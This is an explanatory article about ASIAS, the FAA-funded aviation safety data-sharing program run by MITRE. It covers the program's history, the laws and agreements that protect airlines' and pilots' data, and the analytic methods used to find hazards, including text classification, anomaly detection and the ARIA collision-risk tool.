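# ASIAS: the aviation safety data sharing program that MITRE runs for the FAA and industry

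## What is ASIAS, and why does MITRE run it?

Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS) is a United States program that pools safety data from airlines, other aircraft operators, air traffic controllers and government radar to find hazards before they cause accidents. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil aviation and runs the country's air traffic control, launched the program with the aviation industry in October 2007 and pays for it. The MITRE Corporation, a non-profit research organization, holds and analyzes the data under the oversight of a joint government and industry body now called the United States Aerospace Safety Team (USAST).

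### From studying accidents to pooling data

The program's history goes back to two crashes in 1996. ValuJet flight 592 crashed in May, killing 110 people, and TWA flight 800 crashed in July, killing 230. The following February, a White House commission directed the FAA to cut the rate of fatal accidents by 80% within ten years. According to ASIAS's published timeline, the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST), a group of government and industry representatives, followed in the fall of 1997. Its founding goal was the same 80% reduction in fatal accidents.

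CAST studied accidents in depth, identified their causes and agreed on voluntary measures to address them. This method depended on having accidents to study, and by 2007 fatal crashes of US airliners had become rare enough that the partners wanted another source of evidence. *Pioneering Partnership Celebrates 15 Years of Advancing Aviation Safety*, McCollum's article for MITRE, presents ASIAS as the solution because it looks for hazards in records of ordinary flights.

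An airline can do some of this alone, but not for rare hazards. Suppose a dangerous combination of circumstances occurs once in a million flights. An airline with 1,000 flights a day would see it about once every three years, and could hardly tell whether it was an isolated event or part of a pattern. Pooled data covering 25,000 flights a day would include about nine cases a year.

Sources differ on how many airlines took part at the start. The ASIAS history lists seven airlines that signed memoranda of understanding in 2007, while MITRE's program manager, Edward Walsh, told McCollum that four initially agreed to share their data. Both could be right if some airlines signed before they were ready to share, but neither account explains the difference.

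The program then expanded in stages. It finished its first study, on cockpit terrain warnings, in 2008. In 2010 it gave airlines their first benchmarks, which let each airline compare itself with the pooled figure for all of them. General aviation (roughly, everything from business jets to small private aircraft) began joining in 2013, and helicopter operators in 2020. In 2015 the participants agreed to let analysts link different records of the same flight. ASIAS integrated with the USAST in 2024 and began modernizing its systems in 2025.

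### Why MITRE holds the data

MITRE has worked for the FAA for more than 60 years. In 1990 the FAA set up a research center, the Center for Advanced Aviation System Development (CAASD), and chose MITRE to operate it. CAASD is one of six such centers that MITRE runs for the government, according to Aerospace America's *The MITRE Corporation Shows Its Might in Aviation Development*.

CAASD is a federally funded research and development center (FFRDC). The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers* defines an FFRDC as an organization that meets a special long-term research need that neither the agency's own staff nor ordinary contractors could meet as effectively. An FFRDC gets more access to sensitive and proprietary data than an ordinary contractor would. In return, according to the Department of Transportation's *Notice of Intent to Award a Sole Source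 Contract* (2025), the center must act with objectivity and independence, stay free of organizational conflicts of interest, disclose its affairs fully to its sponsoring agency, and not use its privileged access to compete with private companies. The center does not manufacture hardware or sell software.

This arrangement suited the airlines, probably because MITRE has no enforcement power and no product to sell. The FAA can fine airlines and suspend their pilots' licenses, which gives airlines a reason not to hand it their flight recordings. A commercial analytics company might want to sell what it learned from the recordings, and an airline would not give them to a rival. In a report to Congress, the FAA (2020) called MITRE the "trusted third party" and CAASD a neutral site where the data could be protected from disclosure. Under the terms that ASIAS describes, each contributor still owns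 its data, and no other participant can access it directly.

Even with this legal status, MITRE had to show its partners that it could protect their data and keep them anonymous, Walsh recalled in MITRE's own account of the program. In the early years, airlines refused to take part unless their flight data stayed on servers in their own data centers, which made the analysis slower and clumsier. According to the FAA, the program moved to a central system later, after the airlines had come to trust the arrangement.

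MITRE is more neutral among airlines than between airlines and the FAA. It has no stake in the competition between airlines, but the FAA sponsors and pays it, and an FFRDC owes its sponsor full disclosure of its affairs. Airlines therefore rely on the agreements that govern ASIAS and on de-identification (removing from a record whatever would reveal the person or operator it came from), rather than on MITRE's neutrality, to keep their raw data from the regulator.

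MITRE (2022) announced that the FAA had renewed MITRE's contract to operate CAASD through 2030. Govly's *Definitive Contract Award for Engineering Support Services*, a listing drawn from federal contract data, gives a ceiling of about $2.24 billion for October 2021 to March 2030. Under this cost-plus-fixed-fee contract, the government reimburses MITRE's costs and adds a set fee. The ceiling appears to cover all of CAASD's work for the FAA, so it is a poor guide to what ASIAS costs.

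### Cockpit collision alerts

Much of the data on aircraft coming too close together starts with a cockpit instrument, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS). CAASD led the development of its standards. TCAS works independently of air traffic control. It sends radio queries to the transponders of nearby aircraft, which reply with an identity code and an altitude. TCAS uses the replies to calculate where the other aircraft are and whether they are getting closer.

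TCAS II, the version that US rules require on large airliners, gives two levels of alert. A traffic advisory is a warning to look for another aircraft. A voice announces "Traffic, Traffic" and the other aircraft's symbol changes shape and color on the display. A resolution advisory is an instruction to act, always vertically, such as "Climb, Climb" or "Descend, Descend". If both aircraft have TCAS II, the two units coordinate their instructions.

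The system limits its alerts near the ground. A descending airliner gets no resolution advisories below 900 feet. The designers set limits of this kind because arriving crews were getting alerts about aircraft waiting on the ground to depart. Traffic advisories continue below 900 feet, but below 400 feet they appear only on the display, with no voice alert.

### What each kind of record holds

Much of what is public about the contents of ASIAS comes from an accident investigation. On January 29, 2025, a PSA Airlines regional jet and an Army helicopter collided beside Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates such accidents, reviewed the data sources that might have given warning and describes each of them in *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026).

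That report also reprints a pilot's account of a much less serious encounter at the same airport in April 2024, which helps show how differently the sources record one event. The crew were following the river toward runway 19, fully set up to land, when TCAS alerted them to a helicopter about 300 feet below. As they passed over it, they got a resolution advisory about their vertical speed. They followed it, heard "clear of conflict", returned to their descent path and landed. The pilot never saw the helicopter, complained that controllers had given no warning of it, and suggested timing approaches so that airplanes and helicopters would not cross.

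**Reports from pilots.** The Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP) lets employees of airlines and other aviation companies report safety problems voluntarily, without punishment in most circumstances. A committee of management, union and FAA representatives reviews each report. ASAP reports are confidential. The April 2024 account is public only because it went to a separate NASA system, the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which accepts reports directly or through ASAP, but ASAP reports read much the same. The pilot in that account reported being unable to find the helicopter by eye, noted that no controller had mentioned it, and described what might help. No instrument could have supplied this information. However, ASAP depends on people choosing to report, and PSA told the NTSB that it generally did not learn of traffic conflicts through the program. The number of reports therefore reflects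 how willing people are to file them as well as how often the hazard occurs.

**Flight Operational Quality Assurance (FOQA)** is an airline's program of routinely analyzing the data recorded aboard its aircraft, whether or not anything went wrong. For the April 2024 flight, a FOQA record would show when the resolution advisory occurred, the airplane's height and rate of descent, and how quickly the crew responded. The data can be very detailed. Investigators could tell from the recorder of the jet that crashed in 2025 that the first officer had narrowed the range of a traffic display from 10 nautical miles to 5 at about 8:41 that evening. FOQA data don't show what the crew saw or believed was happening, or anything else the aircraft did not record. According to ASIAS figures in the NTSB report, nearly all flights record resolution advisories, but only about 42% record traffic advisories.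 Airliners get only traffic advisories in the last 900 feet of a descent, so FOQA data are least complete when aircraft are closest to the runway.

**Reports from controllers.** Controllers can file voluntary reports through the Air Traffic Safety Action Program (ATSAP), which is modeled on ASAP. The controller on duty in April 2024 could have used it to explain why no warning went out. Public reports by controllers at the airport, also from the NASA system, suggest what ATSAP reports contain. One describes a helicopter's radio call as "garbled and at times unreadable", and others describe the difficulty of handling helicopters and airplanes at the same time from a single position. Like ASAP, ATSAP collects only what people choose to report. When a pilot and a controller both report the same event, another program matches the two accounts.

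The FAA requires controllers to file a mandatory occurrence report by the end of the shift whenever aircraft may have come closer than the rules allow, or when a pilot tells them about a resolution advisory. If the April 2024 crew mentioned their advisory over the radio, the tower had to file a report. That report would record what happened, but with less explanation than a voluntary report invites. Some required reports may also never be filed. A former quality control specialist at the Washington tower told the NTSB that losses of separation were common there and largely went unreported, and that managers often discouraged filing because it made the facility "look bad". This is one person's testimony, given after she had left the FAA, and the tower's operations manager described a robust safety culture. Still, her account is a reason not to treat the number of mandatory reports as the number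 of events.

**Radar and satellite-based positions.** Ground radar locates aircraft by radio and needs a clear line of sight. With Automatic Dependent Surveillance–Broadcast (ADS-B), the aircraft finds its own position by GPS and broadcasts it, along with its altitude and speed, at least once a second. The FAA has required most aircraft in busy airspace to do this since January 2020. A record of the April 2024 encounter would contain one track for the airplane and one for the helicopter, and an analyst could use them to work out how close the two came.

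These tracks require only a working transponder, so they include aircraft whose operators share no data with ASIAS. That matters at Washington because the Army battalion that flew the helicopter in the 2025 collision had no FOQA or ASAP program of its own. But the tracks have gaps. The helicopter was not broadcasting ADS-B at the time, though radar could still follow it. Its altimeter also sent altitude to the transponder in 100-foot steps, which is coarse for a route where helicopters had to stay below 200 feet. Nor does a track show whether the pilots had each other in sight. Two aircraft may pass close together because one pilot has agreed to keep clear of the other by eye, which is legal and routine, or because neither pilot knows the other is there, and the two cases can look identical on a radar plot.

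### Size, and the two systems called ASIAS

The ASIAS history lists 22 datasets, including weather observations, notices to pilots and recorded air traffic control audio. In January 2026 the NTSB said the main holdings were radar data from more than 120 million flights, digital aircraft data from more than 32 million, and hundreds of thousands of reports from pilots and controllers. The 32 million figure seems low, because the FAA had already reported digital aircraft data from over 31 million flights in March 2020, up from fewer than one million in 2007, and US airlines operate millions of flights a year. Either the later figure was out of date or the two figures count different things.

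Membership grew from 42 participants in 2012 to more than 250 in 2024, including 45 airlines, 15 helicopter organizations and more than 150 participants from general aviation. At the program's fifteenth anniversary in 2022, McCollum said its 46 member airlines accounted for over 99% of US airline operations. The program covers a much smaller share of general aviation, which has more than 220,000 active aircraft in the US by the FAA's count.

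The program shares its name with an FAA website, the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing system, where anyone can search several government safety databases. The FAA stopped adding to one of these, a database of near midair collision reports, in 2021 because of a software change. The site does not include the airlines' flight recordings or the ASAP and ATSAP reports. MITRE holds those separately, and participants see them only as pooled, de-identified results.

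## Why do airlines and pilots hand over data that could be used against them?

A pilot who admits a mistake risks a suspended license or company discipline. If an airline shares its reports and recordings, journalists or plaintiffs' lawyers could obtain them, rivals could study them, and the FAA could search them for violations. Separate agreements and laws address these risks. Agreements between airlines, unions and the FAA protect the pilot from punishment, and two federal statutes restrict what the FAA can release. The airlines' agreements with MITRE keep each airline's raw data away from its competitors and the FAA.

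### Punishment

Suppose a first officer sets the wrong altitude and the airplane climbs 500 feet too high before anyone notices. The first officer files an ASAP report, typically within 24 hours of the end of the working day. The report goes to an event review committee with one member each from the airline's management, the pilots' union and the FAA. The committee decides by consensus, which means every member must be able to accept the decision, even if they would have chosen a different one.

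The committee first decides whether the report qualifies. The pilot must have filed on time, with some allowance for a crew that learned of its mistake later, and the mistake must look inadvertent. The committee excludes reports that appear to involve crime, substance abuse, intentional falsification, gross negligence or deliberate disregard for safety.

If the committee accepts the report, the FAA does not seek a fine or a suspension, and the airline does not use the report to discipline the pilot. The committee can still ask for corrective action, such as retraining, and a pilot who refuses may lose the protection. If the committee excludes the report, the FAA can investigate as it would any other suspected violation.

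The FAA has a seat on the committee, so ASAP does not hide violations from it. The FAA learns about the altitude error but agrees in advance to treat it as a safety problem. The union also has a seat, so its representative can object if management or the FAA breaks the agreement.

A separate FAA rule, adopted in 2001, bars the agency from using data from an approved FOQA program to punish the airline or its employees, except for criminal or deliberate acts.

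### Public disclosure

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone request records held by federal agencies. According to the FAA's *Protection of Voluntarily Submitted Information* (2001), airlines once let FAA staff inspect their FOQA analyses of flight recordings on company premises but would not let them take anything away, because the agency might then have had to release it.

Congress had already addressed the problem in 1996 with section 40123 of title 49 of the US Code. As reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Protection of voluntarily submitted information*, the statute forbids the FAA to disclose voluntarily provided safety information if the agency's head finds that disclosure is likely to discourage people from providing that type of information, that the information helps the FAA do its safety or security work, and that withholding it is consistent with that work.

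The 2001 rule, known as Part 193, sets out how the FAA makes these findings. Normally the FAA publishes a proposed order, takes comments and then issues a final order covering a whole program, so contributors know whether their data will be protected before they submit it. In an urgent case the FAA can skip the comments, but the protection then usually stops covering new submissions after 60 days.

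Once an order is in force, the FAA refuses FOIA requests for the information. If it receives a subpoena, it contacts the contributor and releases the information only if both agree or a court orders it to. It can share the information with another federal agency that needs it for safety or security, but only after that agency promises in writing to protect it and limit who sees it.

The protection applies only to the copy that came through the program. The FAA gives the example of an aircraft straying from its assigned airspace. Part 193 protects the voluntary report of the deviation, but not a separate report from air traffic control. Section 40123 binds only the FAA and those who receive information from it, so a lawyer suing an airline could still ask a court to order the airline to produce its own records.

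Part 193 also lets the FAA disclose protected information in some circumstances. The FAA can publish de-identified summaries to explain a change in policy or regulation, use the information in a criminal investigation, and issue warnings about threats to aviation. It can also disclose information to correct a dangerous condition that persists. This last exception is important for a program meant to find hazards, but the FAA is not required to use it.

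The FAA then issued orders for one program after another:

- In 2003 it protected FOQA data, through the FAA's *Flight Operational Quality Assurance Program (FOQA)* (2003), and ASAP reports. It replaced the ASAP order twenty years later with the FAA's *Amended Designation of Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP) Information As Protected* (2023).
- In 2005 it protected information about airlines' compliance with the voluntary measures that CAST recommends, in the FAA's *Commercial Aviation Safety Team Safety Enhancements* (2005).
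- In 2014 it protected controllers' reports and those of the technicians who maintain air traffic equipment, in the FAA's *Designation of Information Received Through the Air Traffic Safety Action Program* (2014).

### The statute that names ASIAS

In 2012 Congress added section 44735, which bars the FAA from releasing voluntarily submitted ASAP and FOQA information to the public and does not require the agency to make findings first. The ban also covers reports, analyses and directed studies based on that information, including those prepared under ASIAS "or any successor program". The section does not name ATSAP, so controllers' reports probably depend more on the 2014 order.

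However, section 44735 does not protect de-identified information. Most of what ASIAS gives its participants is de-identified, so a literal reading could leave many of the studies the section names unprotected. Airlines might still rely on section 40123 or another FOIA exemption. They also benefit from MITRE's position outside government. FOIA applies to agency records, so a pooled study that stays at MITRE is harder to request than one in the FAA's files.

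The two sets of rules also define de-identification differently. Part 193 requires the FAA to remove the identity of the source and the names of people and companies. The 2012 statute requires removing everything "likely to establish the identity" of whoever submitted the information. The difference would matter if only one airline flew a particular type of aircraft into a small airport. Removing the airline's name might satisfy Part 193, but anyone who knew the schedules could still identify the airline.

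Congress strengthened both statutes in the 2024 FAA Reauthorization Act. It extended section 40123, which had mentioned only agencies, to third parties that receive information from the FAA. It also extended section 44735 to information submitted for safety management systems, the formal processes companies use to identify and control their own risks. This protection applies even when regulations require those systems, so the law now covers some information that is not voluntary in the ordinary sense.

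Section 354 of the same act gave the FAA 180 days, until November 2024, to review section 44735 and to review and update Part 193, making sure that both protected ASAP, FOQA, ATSAP and similar programs. There is little sign that the FAA rewrote Part 193. The copy of its opening section in CustomsMobile's *What does this part cover?*, checked in February 2026, still gave the 2001 rule as its source. The FAA did propose a new order under the existing rule, covering the body that oversees ASIAS.

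### Exposure to competitors and the FAA

The statutes restrict what the FAA tells the public, but they do little to stop the FAA or other airlines from reading an airline's data. For that protection, airlines depend on the memoranda of understanding they sign to join ASIAS. Under these agreements, each airline still owns its data, and participants may use the results only to improve safety.

These are promises in a contract, and they depend on MITRE and the FAA keeping them. Because MITRE answers to the FAA, the agreements need to state clearly what the FAA cannot ask for and give someone other than the FAA the power to decide how the data can be used.

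For most of the program's life, this was the job of the ASIAS Executive Board, which included both government and industry members. The board decided which studies to commission and who could see the results. It has since evolved into the U.S. Aviation Safety Team (USAST). The change followed two recommendations described in USAST's *Newsfeed*. One was to improve the governance of ASIAS and CAST so that they could share safety information better. The other was to bring the separate safety teams for airlines, general aviation, helicopters and drones into one national framework.

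The USAST has two chairs, one from the aviation industry and one from the FAA, chosen by the head of the agency. According to the FAA's *Notice of Proposed Order Designating U.S. Aviation Safety Team (USAST)* (2025), the team's stakeholders include airlines, flight crews, manufacturers, labor unions and air navigation service providers. Unions have their own interest in how flight data is used, because an airline might accept a use that exposed individual pilots but not the company.

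The USAST also manages the Aerospace National Safety Issue Registry (ANSIR), where participants submit possible hazards in a standard format. To count as a system-level issue, a hazard must affect at least one whole segment of the industry or several organizations within a segment. The USAST uses the registry to track each issue as it checks the issue and assigns it to a safety team. Contributors submit issues on the understanding that nobody will publish them until the USAST has validated and approved them.

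### The 2026 order

In August 2025 the FAA proposed to indefinitely protect entries in ANSIR, preliminary analyses, and material from USAST meetings and working groups. The proposal also covered information about whether and how a company had adopted a recommended safety measure, and how well the measure had worked. NATA (2025), a trade association for aviation businesses, filed comments stressing the importance of the protection.

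The FAA finalized the order on October 28, 2026. The FAA's *News Stories* lists it as Order 8070.2, and the Federal Register published it as document 2026-21964. According to *FAA Shields Voluntary Safety Reports* (Ryan, 2026), the order protects safety reports, risk assessments, meeting records and information about how companies carry out recommended improvements. The protection can last indefinitely. Information that participants outside the FAA submit voluntarily is generally exempt from FOIA, which suggests that the FAA's own records do not become secret just because the agency brings them to a USAST meeting.

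The order does not protect information involving possible crime, intentional falsification, reckless conduct, substance abuse or certain other misconduct. The FAA can still publish de-identified or aggregated information to explain a change in regulation or share safety findings. The order does not change other reporting systems, such as NASA's.

The exclusions may be broader than they look. The 2025 proposal also excluded information that would "generally demonstrate a lack of care, judgment, or responsibility". Many useful safety reports contain such information. For example, a crew that forgets a checklist item has shown a lack of care. Ryan mentions only "certain other misconduct", so it is unclear whether this wording survived. If it did, contributors would be relying on the FAA to interpret it narrowly.

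### Is the secrecy worth it?

The main argument for secrecy is that airlines and pilots would stop sharing data without it. Airlines' behavior provides some evidence for this. They withheld FOQA data from the FAA while FOIA might apply to it, and ASIAS membership grew after the protections were in place.

The promises also seem to have been kept. In 2017 the National Business Aviation Association, which represents companies that use business aircraft, said it knew of no data breach, no enforcement case arising from ASIAS and no airline that had withdrawn. The association had an interest in reassuring its members and may not have known of every case, but airlines and unions would have had good reason to complain publicly if a promise had been broken.

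None of this shows how much secrecy the program needs, because protection and participation grew together and no similar program without the protections exists for comparison. NASA's reporting system is the closest thing to a counterexample. It publishes de-identified accounts from pilots and controllers and continues to receive new ones, which suggests that people will keep reporting when the public can read their reports, provided that nobody can tell who wrote them. The comparison is limited because NASA's system does not publish airlines' flight recordings, which are more commercially sensitive.

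When the FAA wrote Part 193, it received about 34 comments, including some from *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press. Some commenters objected that the public needed the information to judge how well the FAA was doing its job, or that the FAA should instead require companies to report. The FAA agreed that the public had an interest in disclosure, but replied that companies legally required to report tend to provide only what the rule demands. The NTSB supported Part 193.

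The FAA and some commenters also disagreed about the word "inhibit". The FAA took it to mean that disclosure would discourage people from submitting information, not that it would stop them altogether. One commenter asked for an objective standard, but the FAA answered that a truly objective one was not possible because it had to judge what the people holding the information might do. This gives the industry considerable influence over the outcome, because the best evidence that airlines would be reluctant to share is usually their own statements, and they have other reasons to prefer secrecy.

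The FAA also argued that withholding this information did negligible harm to the public, which did not have it before. That makes sense for an airline's raw recordings, which the airline would otherwise have kept to itself. It is less convincing for conclusions that the government pays MITRE to draw and then uses to set safety priorities. Outside researchers cannot check whether a hazard has declined or whether the analysts measured it sensibly. Passengers also cannot find out which airlines adopted a recommended measure, even though adoption is voluntary and the public might reasonably want to know who declined.

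Accident investigators face restrictions too. Under a 2012 memorandum, the NTSB needs the ASIAS board's approval both to obtain ASIAS information and to publish it. By its own terms, Section 44735 does not limit the NTSB's authority to investigate, and the NTSB can still get the recorders from a crashed aircraft. The approval requirement matters most when investigators want to know how often the same thing had happened elsewhere, because pooled data is most useful for that. The board does sometimes agree, as it did for the NTSB's report on the Washington collision, which includes ASIAS figures. But the requirement gives a body that includes airlines and the FAA a say over evidence that could embarrass either of them.

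A 2013 audit by the Department of Transportation's inspector general found that FAA safety inspectors still had limited access to ASIAS. Inspectors could view an airline's FOQA trends at that airline, but without the national figures they would have had difficulty telling whether those trends were unusual. The agreement with the airlines keeps inspectors away from identifiable records, but it is less clear why they should not have the pooled trends, which do not reveal what any one airline did.

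Airlines and pilots have good reason to withhold raw recordings and named reports that could be used to punish or sue them, and airlines did withhold recordings when the law didn't protect them. There is much less evidence that publishing carefully de-identified findings would make them stop participating.

Other programs have copied the basic arrangement, including a project to pool airline safety data in the Asia Pacific region. Contributors are harder to reassure when data crosses borders, because the American statutes do not bind foreign governments or courts. An airline in the region has to consider the disclosure laws of each country involved as well as its agreement with whoever holds the data.

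## How does ASIAS turn millions of records into a warning?

MITRE removes identifying details from the records it receives, joins those from the same flight, and looks for patterns across many flights. Groups of government and industry experts then decide whether a pattern is dangerous enough to act on.

### From a record to a safety measure

Suppose an airliner descending through cloud gets a terrain warning, climbs and lands safely. The airline has a recording of the flight, the captain files an ASAP report, the FAA has the radar track, and a weather station has measured the cloud. These records reach MITRE separately.

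MITRE first de-identifies the records. It removes details such as the aircraft's tail number when the records arrive, the FAA told Congress in 2020, and takes names out of the written reports. Analysts still need to know which recording and which report belong to the same flight, so the FAA's solution is to encrypt flight-specific details and remove them before joining the records. Encryption can help because the same flight number and date can always produce the same code, which lets a computer match records without showing an analyst the flight number. The FAA does not explain whether ASIAS does exactly this.

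The next step is data fusion, which builds a single record of the flight. Several radars follow an airliner, and software combines their data into a Threaded Track, one continuous path from departure to arrival. Analysts then attach the flight recording, the written reports, the weather and sometimes the radio conversations. In the example, they might see that the warning came during a steep descent, just after a controller had turned the airplane toward a ridge. They could not learn all of that from the recording or the radar track alone.

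In 2020 the FAA called fusion "a manual and laborious process" and planned to automate it with a new system, ASIAS 2.0, whose first parts were due to be working in 2021. But McCollum's 2022 article still described modernization as a plan, and ASIAS says it began developing and deploying modernized capabilities in 2025. Its history does not mention how much of the fusion is now automated.

ASIAS looks for patterns rather than judging individual events. If a pattern might affect the whole system, the program's Safety Issue Working Group evaluates it first, according to ASIAS. The group shares its findings with the United States Safety Assurance Team, which decides whether to enter the issue in the national registry, ANSIR, and analyze it further. A safety team such as CAST can then assess the risk and choose voluntary measures called safety enhancements.

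CAST's study of go-arounds, in which pilots abandon a landing and climb away, is an example of this last step. According to MITRE's *FY22 Achievements in Aerospace and Transportation* (2023), CAST investigated why pilots seldom go around even when guidance calls for it, and why some go-arounds put the airplane in a dangerous state. MITRE analyzed ASIAS data and briefed the team throughout. CAST then adopted two safety enhancements, one on pilots' decisions and one on their communication with controllers. It planned to judge the results by tracking unstable approaches, such as those that are too fast or too high shortly before landing.

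### Monitoring known risks

For a hazard that experts already understand, ASIAS defines a metric and tracks it over time. For example, it sorts unstable approaches by severity and separates those between 1,000 and 500 feet from those below 500 feet. Its metrics for loss of control include stall warnings and excessive banking. Safety teams use these figures to check whether the measures they adopted are working.

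Analysts can see a change in a metric without knowing its cause. In a brief on terrain alerts during approach and landing, ASIAS reported a slight rise in one type of alert between May 2019 and April 2024 and a possible 50% fall in another. The analysis was still under way, and air traffic had changed greatly during the pandemic.

Benchmarks use the same kind of measurement to compare operators. If an airline found that 3% of its approaches to an airport were unstable, while the pooled figure was 1%, it would know to look at its own training and procedures before blaming the airport. In *Peripheral Vision* (Rosenkrans, 2015), Steve Charbonneau, a business aviation safety manager, described using an ASIAS dashboard to assess the risk of overrunning a runway at Chicago Midway and to see which runways had the problem.

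These dashboards are better for following trends than for catching urgent problems. PSA Airlines told the NTSB that its data took three to six months to appear in them.

### Looking for unknown risks

A metric can only count events that somebody has already defined, so ASIAS relies on tips from people in the field and on software that searches for patterns to find new hazards. Many tips come from InfoShare, a closed meeting where airlines, other operators and the government discuss safety problems. Analysts can then search the pooled data to see whether one airline's problem also occurs elsewhere. People still seem to notice most problems first, as a speaker argued in Flight Safety Foundation's *Unlocking the Full Potential of Safety Data Through Trust and Collaboration*.

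Analysts can also work backward from a dangerous condition. In *No Turning Back* (Rosenkrans, 2011), the FAA's Jay Pardee described searching for "undesired aircraft states", such as extreme bank angles, without first assuming what caused them. Past accidents had shown that these states were dangerous, so analysts could find flights that entered them and look for what those flights had in common.

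If an issue seems important enough, the program's governing body can commission a directed study. Charbonneau told Rosenkrans that dashboard users see processed, de-identified results, while a study team gets closer to the raw data and can develop new ways to analyze it. The team can also design new dashboards, so a directed study of a poorly understood hazard can produce a metric for monitoring it afterward. ASIAS had completed ten directed studies by 2015. MITRE's count of more than 150 studies by 2022 probably includes many smaller analyses.

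### Finding the right reports

Written reports are hard to search because people describe the same thing in different ways. One pilot writes "helicopter", another writes "helo", and a third mentions only "traffic below us". There are four main ways to deal with this.

A keyword search finds reports that contain chosen words. It is easy to check, but it misses reports that use unexpected wording and returns irrelevant ones, such as a report that mentions a helicopter parked beside the runway.

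A classifier learns from reports that people have labeled. It finds the words and phrases that best separate close calls from other reports, then uses them to score each new report. It flags reports that score above a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more real cases but produces more false alarms.

False alarms are a particular problem for rare events. According to the NTSB, 85 of the 16,116 ASAP reports linked to Washington National between February 2020 and October 2024 described close calls between airplanes and helicopters. A classifier that caught 90% of these close calls and wrongly flagged 1% of the other reports would return about 77 true hits and 160 false ones, so only about a third of its flags would be right. The 90% and 1% rates are assumptions, not measurements of ASIAS software. If one report in ten described a close call, about 91% of the same classifier's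 flags would be right.

An analyst could still save a great deal of work by reading 237 reports instead of 16,116. But a chart made automatically from the flags would show almost three times the true number of close calls. It would also rise whenever pilots filed more reports of any kind, even if close calls had not increased.

A topic model needs no labels. It groups words that tend to appear together into topics and treats each report as a mixture of them. One topic might contain "runway", "taxi" and "hold short", and an analyst would have to recognize that it concerns airplanes entering runways by mistake. Topic models can help analysts notice a growing theme that nobody thought to search for, but they are less reliable for rare hazards. The 85 close calls make up about 0.5% of the Washington reports, so a model could easily spread them across larger topics.

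A language model is a neural network trained on large amounts of text. It uses context, so it can often recognize that "he passed right under us" describes a close call even without the word "helicopter". It can also sort reports with few or no labeled examples and summarize hundreds of them. But it can leave out a rare but important case or add details that no pilot reported, so people need to check its summaries against the original reports.

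Little is public about which of these methods ASIAS uses and how well they work. In 2020 the FAA said it planned to use topic modeling and automatic classification. ASIAS now says it uses artificial intelligence and machine learning to find patterns, but its description does not name the methods or give error rates. The NTSB's report on the Washington collision includes one example of what such methods produce, a summary of pilot and controller reports based on an FAA "artificial intelligence categorization model". The NTSB does not identify the type of model. The summary lists themes found in "several" or "multiple" reports without giving counts, so readers cannot tell which problems were most common.

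Outside researchers can test text-analysis methods on NASA's public reports. NASA's analysts have already coded these reports by subject, and researchers can use the codes to train a classifier and check its output. But a method that works on these reports may not work on ASAP or controllers' reports, which can differ in format and wording.

An early FAA study also drew mostly on databases outside the airlines' confidential programs. In August 2006, a Comair jet crashed after taking off from the wrong runway at Lexington, Kentucky. Rosenkrans reports in *Preventive Fusion (Expanded Version)* that FAA analysts then used text-mining software to search 5.4 million records in ten days and found 116 earlier wrong-runway events. Pardee was disappointed that nobody had foreseen the accident, but acknowledged that the analysts now knew what they were looking for.

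### Finding unusual flights

The simplest way to search flight recordings is to set limits. If an airplane descends too fast or banks too steeply, the software records an exceedance. This works for dangers that experts can define in advance.

Anomaly detection instead compares flights with one another. For each landing, a computer could record the airplane's speed, height and rate of descent at every mile from the runway. It would then measure how much these numbers differ from those of similar flights and flag the most unusual landings. An airplane might stay within every limit but still stand out because it was slightly fast, slightly high and late extending its flaps.

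In 2008, Pardee described applying this approach to flight paths that looked different from the rest. He stressed that an unusual path was not necessarily unsafe and that experts had to find out why it happened. Rosenkrans's articles explain the aim of the approach but not the algorithm.

Anomaly detection can also miss a dangerous practice that has become common. ASIAS's *Instrument Landing System (ILS) Autopilot Coupled Approaches* (2024) examines approaches where pilots are not allowed to let the autopilot follow the instrument landing system (ILS), the radio beams that guide airplanes to a runway. An irregular beam can make the autopilot pitch the airplane suddenly. At six approaches with a complete ban, about 41% of flights still had the autopilot on below 1,000 feet, including 17% with it on below 600 feet. A search for unusual flights might have found nothing wrong because so many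 flights used the autopilot this way. ASIAS found the problem by comparing the recordings with the restrictions on the charts.

The figures were preliminary, and the recordings covered only participating operators. ASIAS also could not confirm from the recordings that every crew was flying the ILS approach, so it planned to check the crews' radio conversations with controllers.

### Scoring close encounters with ARIA

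Aviation Risk Identification and Assessment (ARIA), which MITRE developed with the FAA, searches radar data for aircraft that might collide. The traditional method is to count breaches of a separation standard. According to CANSO's *Air Navigation Safety Performance* (2026), that standard might be three or five nautical miles horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically. But a breach can be harmless, and two aircraft can be in danger without breaking a rule, as in an example labeled "Compliant, High Risk" in FAA (2019) slides on ARIA.

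ARIA starts with every pair of airborne aircraft less than 8.33 nautical miles apart horizontally, whatever their difference in height. Two airliners approaching each other at a combined 1,000 knots would cover that distance in 30 seconds. For each pair, ARIA repeatedly combines the current distance, the projected closest distance and the closing speed into a single number from zero to infinity, with lower values meaning greater risk.

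Two pairs of airplanes might each be two miles apart at the same height, with one pair flying side by side at the same speed, so the distance is not shrinking, and the other flying head-on. ARIA would give the head-on pair a lower value, which means higher risk, while a simple distance rule would treat both pairs alike.

If the value falls far enough, ARIA sends the encounter to an FAA quality assurance team. Reviewers still need to find out whether the pilots had each other in sight. MITRE's *FY21 Achievements in Aerospace and Transportation* (2022) says ARIA covers all US airspace in near-real time, so it can flag an encounter much sooner than the airlines' dashboards can. ASIAS analysts can also use its data. MITRE has released an open-source edition, *OpenARIA*, so outsiders can examine a version of the software.

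### Terrain warnings

Pilots descending through the mountains toward Oakland, California, were getting cockpit terrain warnings, according to Aviation Week's *CAST Tackles New And Old Safety Problems*. Crews elsewhere also reported warnings that seemed wrong or too cautious. If such warnings were common, pilots might hesitate when a warning was real.

ASIAS studied terrain warnings in its first directed study, approved in December 2007. Analysts took the locations of the warnings from flight recordings and compared them with terrain maps, radar tracks and the minimum altitudes to which controllers could direct airplanes. They found that some controllers' instructions required sharp turns or fast descents near high ground. The warning systems did not contain the controllers' minimum altitudes, and older versions of the software seemed to handle rising terrain less well.

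McCollum says the study identified factors behind warnings when aircraft were not at risk. Rosenkrans's earlier account suggests some warnings were more serious. On one day at one airport, at least six arriving airplanes flew below the controllers' minimum altitude, and airplanes on those paths had triggered warnings.

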